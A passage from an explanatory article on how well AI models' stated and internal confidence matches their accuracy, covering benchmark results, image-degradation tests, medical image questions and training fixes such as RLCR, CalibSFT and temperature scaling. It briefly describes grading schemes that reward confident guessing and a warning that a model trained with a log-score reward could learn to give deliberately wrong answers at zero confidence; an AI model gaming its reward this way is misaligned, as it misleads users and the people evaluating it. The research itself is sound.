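| Early December 2026 | Second-highest accuracy | 46.5% | 20 |

When the test came out in early 2025, models typically had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. Much of the improvement since then comes from higher accuracy, because a model that always states 95% confidence becomes better calibrated as it gets more answers right. But accuracy doesn't explain all the differences between models. The second-ranked model in December 2026 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have practically the same accuracy, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points.

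A useful check, suggested by Han and colleagues, is to replace the model's confidence values with random numbers between 0 and 100. In April 2025, o3 had an error of 34 points, compared with 83 for its predecessor o1, but random numbers attached to o3's answers gave 36. The main change was that o3 spread its confidence over the whole range. On a test where most answers are wrong, lower confidence reduces the error even if it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

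By the same check, the current leader is worse calibrated than if its confidence scores were random. At its accuracy of 54.8%, evenly spread random confidence scores would give an error of about 29 points, the square root of 1/12 + (0.548 − 0.5)², but its actual error is 39. Of the models with a listed calibration error in December 2026, only one, at 20 points, had a lower error than o3.

HLE probably exaggerates overconfidence, because its creators accepted a question for review only if several leading models got it wrong. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. Wikipedia cites a July 2025 investigation by the research organisation FutureHouse, which suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A model that confidently gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong and counted as overconfident. Claude Opus 4.6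 was underconfident in every category of ConfidenceBench but had a calibration error of 46 points on HLE, where Scale Labs describes models as systematically overconfident.

Developers' own reports tend to cover related questions rather than calibration itself. The hallucinations chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) has one subsection, which covers performance in cases that users flagged. These cases can show whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but measuring calibration also requires answers that users did not flag. Other evaluators measure whether a model declines to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked 15th on this measure in a test called AA-Omniscience, though it ranked first for factual recall, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI.

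## Measuring confidence when the model must read an image

An image gives a model more ways to be wrong. Suppose a user uploads a bar chart and asks how much sales grew between two years. The model may misread a bar but calculate correctly, or read both bars correctly but get the subtraction wrong. It may also ignore the chart and give a growth figure common in text about sales.

Answers of that last kind are common when a picture alters something familiar. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed leading models of the time an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three, and the models did not notice the extra stripe. Across seven kinds of pictures, including animals and chess boards, the models counted correctly only 17% of the time. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by 21 points, which suggests that familiar surroundings prompted the remembered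 answer. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) likewise reports that in five open models, strong expectations from language could cancel the benefit of relevant visual evidence.

A single confidence number doesn't show whether a model is more likely to have misread a chart or miscalculated. If a model has a 60% chance of reading the chart correctly and a 95% chance of calculating correctly from a correct reading, its answer has about a 57% chance of being right. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same result, but the user should recheck the chart in the first case and the calculation in the second. A model that ignores the chart could also state 57% confidence, and it would be perfectly calibrated if 57% of its guesses were right.

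### High scores without the images

Models can often guess the right answer to a question about an image they haven't seen. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models visual questions in 20 categories but left out the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing image without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy without the images, and medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer this way. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

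A low expected calibration error doesn't show that a model's confidence depends on the image. The model could learn from the wording which questions it tends to get right, and so be well calibrated without using the image. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) reports calibration errors for the token probabilities of seven models on two general benchmarks. The errors were 4 to 13 points on MMBench but 12 to 44 points on MMStar, whose creators selected questions that require the image. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty, which may explain part of the gap.

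### A test procedure

Testing whether confidence depends on the image requires changing the image and keeping the question the same:

1. Ask a set of questions with the original images. Record whether each answer is right, the stated confidence and, where the provider allows it, the token probabilities.
2. Repeat the questions with increasingly degraded images, for example darker or more blurred ones.
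3. Repeat them with the evidence needed for the answer removed.
4. Compare how far accuracy and each kind of confidence fell, and compute the AUROC separately for each condition.

When an image is degraded, the model's confidence should fall about as much as its accuracy. If slight blur causes no extra errors, confidence should stay the same. If the image no longer shows the evidence needed to answer, confidence should equal the chance of guessing correctly, which is higher if the question's wording gives away the answer.

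Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, gradually added noise to the part of the image that contained the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but average confidence, computed from token probabilities, hardly changed. They then trained a model on pairs of clean and noisy images. After training, its confidence dropped more than four times as much as before when the image was noisy or partly covered, but its expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images only improved from 0.646 to 0.622. Confidence can thus become more sensitive to the image while remaining badly calibrated, so testers have to measure both sensitivity and calibration.

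One way to remove the visual evidence is to blur it. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, used detection software to find the object a question was about and blurred only that region. In six open models, the next-token probabilities stayed almost the same on 40 to 97% of the samples, depending on the model and the question set. On 83 such samples, the blur had registered in the part of the model that processes images, where a probe could tell blurred from clean images with 72 to 79% accuracy, but the models' top answer changed on only 2 to 11% of the samples.

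An answer that stays the same when the image is blurred isn't always a fault, since a blurred dog may still look like a dog, or the rest of the scene may provide the answer. On one of Zhang's question sets, Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate was 15% on the samples where blur had the least effect and 25% on those where it had the most. Wrong answers that are both confident and insensitive to the image are the worrying ones. Zhang shows six examples that blurring did not affect and that three models all got wrong with token probabilities above 99%, so a threshold on internal confidence would accept all of them.

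Blanking out the whole image is simpler, but Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Confidence*, object that a blank image is an artificial input. Confidence may fall because the input is strange, even if the model normally makes little use of images. They instead swap in another real image for which the same question has a different answer. If the question is whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart, for example, they replace an X-ray of an enlarged heart with one of a normal heart. They keep the pairs where the model is right about the original and wrong about the replacement. The score is the share of these pairs in which confidence is higher for the original, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't respond to the change, and 1 means that it is always lower for the replacement. A stricter version uses only pairs in which the model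 gives the same answer to both images, so that a change of answer cannot explain the difference.

### Two small models and damaged photographs

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, July 2026) compared models' stated and internal confidence on images degraded in ways common to phone photographs. Internal confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer. The test used 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels, and two open models with about 2 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Ferdous applied compression, motion blur, low light, glare, rotation, and shrinking and re-enlarging, each at three levels of severity. With the clean images, this gave 3,800 answers.

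Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 87 and 90% in every condition. In many conditions, it distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as chance, while the model's internal confidence reached an AUROC of 0.99. SmolVLM produced a usable confidence number in only one of fifteen attempts, so Ferdous measured only its internal confidence, which had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.96.

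The figure of 0.99 needs caution. The model was so accurate that many conditions contained only one or two wrong answers, and an AUROC that rests on one error shows only where that error ranked. In two of the compression conditions with an internal AUROC of 0.99, stated confidence scored a perfect 1.00. Ferdous names four conditions in which the advantage of internal confidence is statistically robust, but each of them contains a single error. The conditions with more errors are better evidence:

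| Qwen2-VL-2B | Wrong answers out of 100 | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare, medium | 7 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Glare, severe | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Low light, medium | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Motion blur, severe | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Shrinking, severe | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Low light, severe | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Internal confidence was clearly better in the first five rows, and the 95% intervals for the two measures don't overlap in the medium low light, motion blur and shrinking conditions. Both measures failed in severe low light, where accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, while stated confidence fell by 3 points and internal confidence by 6. In the same condition, SmolVLM's accuracy dropped to 42% and its internal AUROC was 0.54. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model, because no confidence threshold would catch this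 failure.

Adjusting the model's confidence using clean images doesn't help either. Ferdous fitted a standard correction to Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence, which reduced the ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it on severely dark images from 0.650 to 0.756. The correction was designed to offset underconfidence, which the model showed only on good images.

The stated confidence may have been nearly constant partly because the prompt contained a sample reply with a confidence of 85. The results also come from one set of food photographs and two very small models, and the four-option format gave the models no way to say that the picture was too dark. The results are consistent with the gap between internal and stated confidence that Miao and Ungar found in text models, but they provide little evidence about the large commercial models that most people use.

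### Medical images

Overconfidence about images matters most in medicine, where a user may have no way to check the answer. Byun (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested three families of open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on medical image questions and found that neither larger models nor different prompts removed the overconfidence. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose from images that did not exist, it tended to report disease, including melanoma and heart attacks that need immediate treatment. A patient whose skin photograph failed to upload could receive such an answer with no warning that the image was missing.

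In *Just how sure are you?* (June 2026), Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues tried to train models to base their stated confidence on the evidence. They made four versions of each question, pairing either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or a set with new wrong options. The model answered each version ten times. Training then pushed its stated confidence toward the share of correct answers, and the difference in confidence between versions toward the difference in accuracy. If a model got eight of ten right with the real image and three of ten with the black one, its confidence should be 50 percentage points lower with the black image.

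The table shows the results for MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, after training on 4,000 questions from OmniMedVQA. The last column is the Brier score the trained model would get if it gave its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

| Question set | Accuracy after training | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after | Brier score after | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
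| OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.63 → 0.93 | 0.111 | 0.157 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.53 → 0.64 | 0.243 | 0.249 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.257 | 0.179 |

On OmniMedVQA, training made the model's confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but its ECE got slightly worse. The reason may be a training term that pulls confidence toward 50% to keep it from collapsing to the extremes. For MedGemma, this term had four times the weight of the one that matches confidence to accuracy. If those were the only two terms, training would favor 60% confidence on a question the model always gets right.

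The shift toward 50% also makes the result on PMC-VQA look better than it is. Accuracy there is 46%, so moving every confidence value close to 50% would by itself produce a low ECE. The Brier score is barely better than that of a constant confidence value. On MedXpertQA, which requires several steps of clinical reasoning, the trained model was worse than a constant, and none of the methods that Senoglu and colleagues compared separated right from wrong answers much better than chance. A clinician could use this model's confidence to decide which answers to check on questions like those it trained on, but not on the hardest questions, where a warning would be most useful.

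### VL-Calibration

The training method of Senoglu and colleagues still produces a single confidence number. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, published in April, split it in two. Their model first describes what it sees in the image, then reasons from the description and gives an answer. It then rates its visual confidence and its reasoning confidence separately, each from 0 to 10. After rescaling both to lie between 0 and 1, the method combines them with the harmonic mean:

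c = 2vr / (v + r)

Here v is visual confidence and r is reasoning confidence. Their harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. With v = 0.2 and r = 1, the combined confidence is 0.33, whereas the ordinary average is 0.6. However, the two ratings are not literal probabilities. If a model had an 80% chance of reading the image correctly and then an 80% chance of reasoning correctly, it would have a 64% chance of getting both right, but the harmonic mean is 80%.

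Training reasoning confidence is fairly easy because the correct answer is known. Nobody has labelled whether each description of an image is correct, so Xiao and colleagues estimate visual certainty from two signals:

- Dependence on the image. The method hides a random 80% of the image and measures how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. A large change means that the description depends on the picture.
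- Certainty about the wording. The method computes the average entropy of the token probabilities in the description. Low entropy means that the model has a clear favourite at each step.

The visual certainty score is the logarithm of the first quantity minus the logarithm of the second, so it is high when a description depends on the image and the model assigns its words high confidence. Xiao and colleagues checked the score on 1,500 image descriptions, using Gemini 3 Pro to label which were correct. The score had an AUROC of 0.746, so it is a useful but noisy substitute for real labels.

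The method then converts the score to a value s between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the other scores in the same training batch. An average description therefore gets a target of about 0.5, whether most descriptions in the batch are right or wrong. This makes visual confidence relative. It can show that one description is more doubtful than another, but not how often such descriptions are correct.

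During training, the model answers each question eight times, and the answers with higher rewards become more likely in future. The main reward is:

reward = y − 2(c − y)² − 0.4(v − s)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the answer is wrong, s is 0.3, and the model rates both confidences at 0.9. The reward is 0 − 2 × 0.81 − 0.4 × 0.36, or about −1.76. If the model instead rates its visual confidence at 0.3, the combined confidence is 0.45 and the reward is about −0.41. The penalty is thus much smaller when the model signals that it may have misread the image. When an answer earns a low reward, a further adjustment increases the penalty by up to 10% for words in the description with low visual certainty and reduces it by up to 10% for words with high certainty.

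Xiao and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3-VL on 12,000 visual reasoning questions and tested them on thirteen benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. They compared the results with RLCR, a method that rewards accuracy and the calibration of a single confidence number.

| Average over 13 benchmarks | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 51.6% | 0.524 | 0.421 |
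| Qwen3-VL-4B, RLCR | 70.4% | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 61.0% | 0.553 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 0.071 |

As with the scores on Humanity's Last Exam, much of the improvement over the untrained model comes from higher accuracy. The 21-point gain in accuracy would by itself roughly halve the 4B model's ECE. The comparison with RLCR is more informative because the accuracies are similar. Splitting the confidence in two had almost no effect by itself, with an ECE of 0.164. Most of the improvement over RLCR came from adding the visual certainty signal, which lowered the ECE to 0.121 and raised the AUROC from 0.682 to 0.751.

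Xiao and colleagues tested whether confidence depended on the image by removing the images from DynaMath, a set of visual maths problems. The trained 4B model's average confidence fell from 83% to 22%, compared with a fall from 94% to 53% with RLCR and from 93% to 70% in the untrained model. This is good evidence that the trained model's confidence responds to a missing image, but a missing image is much easier to detect than a misread one. Xiao and colleagues also labelled 1,000 responses by hand and found that visual confidence was substantially lower when the model had misread the image. However, misread images were still the main cause of the trained model's confident errors.

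### Does confidence follow what the model wrote?

In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (September 2026), Yang, Han and colleagues argued that this kind of training lowers ECE without tying confidence to the model's description of the image or to its reasoning. A model could get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each type of question, without checking its work on the question at hand. They tested Qwen3-VL before and after VL-Calibration by changing the text the model had written, keeping the image the same, and measuring its confidence again.

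The first test replaced the description with a different one. In the trained 4B model, confidence stayed nearly the same in 82 to 90% of cases, compared with about 40% in the untrained model. But the instructions for writing the replacements required them to be consistent with the image and preserve the answer. Confidence should stay the same when one accurate description replaces another, so this result is weak evidence of a fault. Replacing the answer is a better test. Confidence then stayed nearly the same in 78 to 89% of cases, up from 58 to 72% before training.

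In another test, Yang and colleagues hid the description and reasoning from the model when it rated its confidence, leaving the image and the answer visible. They expected confidence to fall. It fell by 4 points in the untrained 4B model and 8 points in the untrained 8B model. In the trained models, it rose by 1 point in the 4B model, which was not statistically significant, and by 2 points in the 8B model.

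This test has a flaw, because good reasoning should raise confidence and bad reasoning should lower it. If a model were perfectly calibrated both with and without its reasoning, its average confidence would equal its accuracy in both conditions, and the average change would be zero however carefully it used the reasoning. A score near zero is therefore compatible with both the fault that Yang and colleagues describe and ideal behaviour.

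They also looked at points where the model wrote phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck", which appeared in 57% of the trained 4B model's responses. Confidence did not consistently fall after these phrases. A model that rechecks a step and finds it correct has reason to become more confident, so this result is not clearly a failure.

The strongest evidence comes from a test by Yang and colleagues on more than 18,000 questions. For each question, they took a correct description, line of reasoning and answer, and inserted one error into one of the three, such as a wrong colour or a false calculation. The errors lowered confidence by an average of only 5 points in the trained 4B model and 7 points in the trained 8B model, slightly less than before training. Errors in the description had the least effect. A third of all the errors replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so a 60-point drop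 on those alone would have made the average drop about 20 points. Some errors were hard to spot, since another model asked to find the faulty version succeeded only 72 to 76% of the time, but that is far from enough to explain such small drops in confidence.

Yang and colleagues also tested the models on two broader sets of visual questions, MM-Vet and GQA. VL-Calibration worsened the 4B model's ECE from 0.317 to 0.352 on MM-Vet and from 0.200 to 0.223 on GQA. It improved the 8B model's ECE on both. AUROC hardly changed for either model, so the large gain in discrimination on the original benchmarks did not carry over.

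Xiao and colleagues found that confidence responded when they changed the image, while Yang and colleagues found that it barely responded when they changed the text. Both findings can be true, because a model's confidence may depend mainly on the image and the question, and little on its own explanation. Its confidence could then be well calibrated on average, but "90% confident" after a detailed explanation would not mean that the model had checked the explanation. As of early December 2026, Xiao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

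Xie and colleagues, who also published in September, suggest leaving the model unchanged instead of training it to state its confidence. Their method, DualRead, estimates confidence from the model's internal activity just before and just after it answers, including how well the answer fits the relevant parts of the image. On seven sets of medical questions and two small models, this separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. Because the method requires access to the model's internal activity, users of a commercial chatbot would benefit only if the provider computed and displayed the estimate.

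## Correcting a miscalibrated model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, usually with some reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. Much of the overconfidence seems to arise during post-training, which is why many remedies change the rewards.

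### Where overconfidence comes from

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) gives a short argument for this. The training loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the text that comes next. If the model systematically gave some group of texts too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss, so training tends to remove the excess.

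Calibration at this stage doesn't prevent errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also conclude that a model that never errs must be miscalibrated, in the sense that its probabilities for whole texts no longer match the training text. An assistant that declines to guess birthdays departs from that text, but its confidence in its other answers can still match its accuracy.

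GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is the best-known case of a model losing calibration. OpenAI's plots for multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model was well calibrated but became less so after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can make a model overconfident even if nobody prefers confident answers. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and both figures are accurate. If it picks answers in those proportions, it is right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if it always picks A. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the model's probability for A toward 100%, while the chance that A is right stays at 60%.

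Training on human preferences may add to the problem. Many developers ask people to compare pairs of responses, train a reward model to predict their choices, and train the language model to score well with the reward model. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), this process rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies in which initially well-calibrated models tended to become overconfident after reinforcement learning. The GPT-4 plots fit this explanation, but they can't separate the effect of raters' preferences from the effect of the push toward a single answer. They also cover only token probabilities, which are sometimes worse calibrated than stated confidence after such training.

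### How grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit.

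Particle News' *OpenAI says incentives drive AI hallucinations, calls for scoreboard overhaul* gives company figures for two models on one test. A GPT-5 model declined 52% of the questions, got 26% wrong, and got 22% right, while the older o4-mini declined 1%, got 75% wrong, and got 24% right. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

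Kalai and colleagues propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and a model that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2, which would lower the threshold to 67%.) With a penalty of 3, the GPT-5 model would score −56 per 100 questions and o4-mini −201, so the ranking would reverse, though both would still score lower than a model that declined every question.

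Guessing is mathematically the best strategy when answers are graded only as right or wrong. Such grading is a plausible explanation for why models remain overconfident, since developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model. But it explains why a model answers instead of declining better than it explains why the model states 95% confidence in a guess. Most graders ignore stated confidence, so a model could guess and state 20% confidence without lowering its score.

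Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the confidence it stated. Its accuracy on the training task rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. After training, its Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) were both 0.37, equal to the share of answers it got wrong, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model produces this pattern when it states close to 100% confidence for nearly every answer.

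### Temperature scaling

The simplest remedy leaves the model alone and adjusts its confidence afterwards. A network computes a score z for each possible token and converts the scores to probabilities. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in 2017, divides every score by a number T before the conversion:

probability of option i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

If T is above 1, the probabilities move closer together and confidence falls. If T is below 1, confidence rises. The tester chooses the T that gives the best fit on a set of questions with known answers.

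With two outcomes, right and wrong, T = 2 amounts to taking the square root of the odds. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A confidence of 70% becomes about 60%, and 50% stays the same. For the 100 answers used earlier to explain ECE, this correction gives:

| Original confidence | After scaling with T = 2 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 70% |
| 70% | 60% | 60% |
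| 50% | 50% | 55% |

The ECE falls from 0.14 to about 0.04, so the new confidence values are closer to the model's actual accuracy. The AUROC stays at 0.57 because the order of the values hasn't changed, so they are no better for telling wrong answers from right ones.

A closely related method, Platt scaling, has two adjustable numbers. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, write it as

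new confidence = σ(w × logit(old confidence) + b)

Here the logit is the logarithm of the odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability. Temperature scaling is the special case with w = 1/T and b = 0. The term b can shift all the values up or down, which temperature scaling can't do. In a comparison that included temperature scaling, Yeh and colleagues found that Platt scaling consistently worked best.

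Both methods need only a confidence value for each answer and a few hundred or more questions with known answers. The confidence can come from token probabilities, repeated samples or the model's own statement, so outsiders can correct a commercial model. However, the correction may work poorly on questions unlike those used to fit it. If a model is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, no single T is right for both. For example, the correction that Ferdous fitted on clear food photographs made calibration worse on dark ones.

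A corrected number also has no effect on readers who see only the original text. Yeh and colleagues therefore use the number to rewrite the answer. They built a list of hedging phrases and estimated how much confidence each one conveys. For each answer, their system finds the phrases closest to the corrected confidence, and a language model works them into the text. In tests on five open models, this improved calibration by up to 58% on the kinds of questions used for fitting. But language models, not people, estimated the confidence that the phrases and the rewritten answers conveyed, so the result doesn't show that human readers would get the right impression.

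### Rewards based on proper scoring rules

A more ambitious approach is to train the model to state honest confidence in the first place. Damani and colleagues add a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the model's stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, a stated confidence of p maximizes the expected reward, because the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so giving an answer that is less likely to be right lowers the expected reward, even if it makes the stated confidence more accurate.

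Not every proper scoring rule has this property. The logarithmic rule gives ln(c) for a correct answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. If it replaced the Brier term, a model with a 50% chance of being right could expect a reward of at most 0.5 + ln(0.5) = −0.19. It could get a reward of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues show that a suitable version of their reward avoids this problem with any bounded rule, meaning one that caps the penalty.

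They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked facts it needed to be sure of the answer. They then tested the model on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
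|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task with almost no loss of accuracy, and it also improved discrimination. On new tasks, the calibration error was seven times as large, but still about half that of the untrained model. Training for correct answers alone had made calibration on new tasks worse. RLCR's Brier score on new tasks was 0.21. A model with the same accuracy that stated 56% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.25, so RLCR's confidence values carried only a little information about individual answers on those tasks.

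The gain was smaller when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead. On new tasks, the ECE was 0.25 for RLCR and 0.27 for the better of two separate confidence models, and their Brier scores were equal. Some of the benefit comes from having the model write more. The model trained with RLCR on HotpotQA writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence score, which raised the average response from 92 tokens to 249. Without the analysis, the average was 113 tokens and the ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Prompting the model trained only for correct answers to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE just from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward improved calibration much more than the prompt did.

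Rewarding Doubt, a method that Stangel and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the logarithmic rule:

reward = ln(c) if the answer is right, ln(1 − c) if it is wrong

The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the method clips the values to keep every penalty finite. The logarithmic rule penalizes extreme overconfidence much more than the Brier score does. Going from 90% to 99% confidence in a wrong answer raises the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98, but it doubles the logarithmic penalty from 2.3 to 4.6. Damani and colleagues warn that, because the reward has no separate term for correctness, a model could learn to give deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence.

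ConfTuner, from Li and colleagues in 2025, also uses a proper scoring rule, but for fine-tuning rather than as a reward in reinforcement learning. All three methods change the model's weights, so only the model's developer, or someone using an open model, can apply them. VL-Calibration, described in the section on images, extends the idea behind RLCR to two confidence values.

### Training confidence separately from reasoning

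One way to prevent deliberately wrong answers is to train the model's reasoning first and its confidence afterwards. Wang and colleagues tested Rewarding Doubt with this two-stage training on Qwen3-8B. The model's accuracy on mathematics was 65.6%, compared with 64.2% for a model trained only to give correct answers, so there was no sign that it had learned to answer wrongly on purpose.

Wang and colleagues were mainly concerned with a different obstacle, which is that reinforcement learning can only reward or punish responses the model produces. Suppose a model states low confidence in 1% of its responses, and training samples eight responses to each question. The chance that at least one of them states low confidence is about 8%, so for most questions there is no low-confidence response to reinforce. They prove that the push toward or away from a confidence value shrinks in proportion as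 the model states that value less often.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of correct answers to that question and its own score, 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model was right 60% of the time, the target is 80% for a correct response and 30% for a wrong one. Across the 50 responses, these targets average 60%, which matches the model's accuracy. Wang and colleagues train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that it practices stating low confidence. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't copy mistakes.

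The training questions were all mathematical. The table shows averages over eight sets of mathematics questions and eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
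| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169 | 0.811 | 0.240 | 0.699 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| CalibSFT, then Rewarding Doubt | 0.143 | 0.870 | 0.189 | 0.739 |

On the other tasks, CalibSFT alone improved calibration but worsened discrimination. It cut the ECE almost in half, from 0.469 to 0.255, but the AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. The model had become less confident overall, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy. The original model's ranking would have been slightly more useful to someone deciding which answers to check. The Brier score improved from 0.45 to 0.29, but stating the model's average accuracy of 46% for every answer would have scored better, at 0.25.

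Adding reinforcement learning after CalibSFT improved both measures, but the results on unfamiliar tasks are still modest. CalibSFT followed by Rewarding Doubt had the best Brier score of the methods in the table, 0.22, which is about 10% lower than a constant confidence would have scored. RLCR without CalibSFT scored 0.31, worse than a constant. The comparison favors the constant, because choosing it requires knowing the model's accuracy on the new task, which nobody knows in advance. Still, it shows that these confidence values reveal little about individual answers once the questions change.

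Users who see confidence expressed in words instead of numbers would also benefit. When Wang and colleagues trained the model to state "low", "medium" or "high" confidence, CalibSFT lowered RLCR's ECE on the other tasks from 0.241 to 0.203.

### Steering internal activity

Miao and Ungar found that accuracy and stated confidence lie along nearly separate directions in a model's activations, and used this finding to correct stated confidence without retraining. They gave a model the same question with eleven instructions, ranging from very cautious to very confident, and recorded its activations. They then subtracted the average activations at low stated confidence from those at high stated confidence to get a steering vector. Adding a positive multiple of this vector while the model writes raises its stated confidence, and adding a negative multiple lowers it. For Mistral-7B, average stated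 confidence on a set of mathematics problems ranged from 23% with strong negative steering to 99% with strong positive steering.

Calibration requires a different amount of steering for each question. The method first uses a probe to predict from the model's activations how likely it is to solve the problem. It then looks up the amount of steering that, on average, produces a confidence rating equal to that likelihood, and asks the model to rate its confidence without solving the problem. The model solves the problem in a separate run. When Miao and Ungar steered the model while it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response, its accuracy fell.

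On mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures aren't comparable with the results for RLCR because Miao and Ungar averaged 50 confidence ratings for each question and compared the average with the share of 50 attempts that succeeded. A single answer is either right or wrong, so one rating of one answer would look much noisier. The confidence also refers to the question and not to a particular answer, so it can't distinguish a lucky attempt from an unlucky one.

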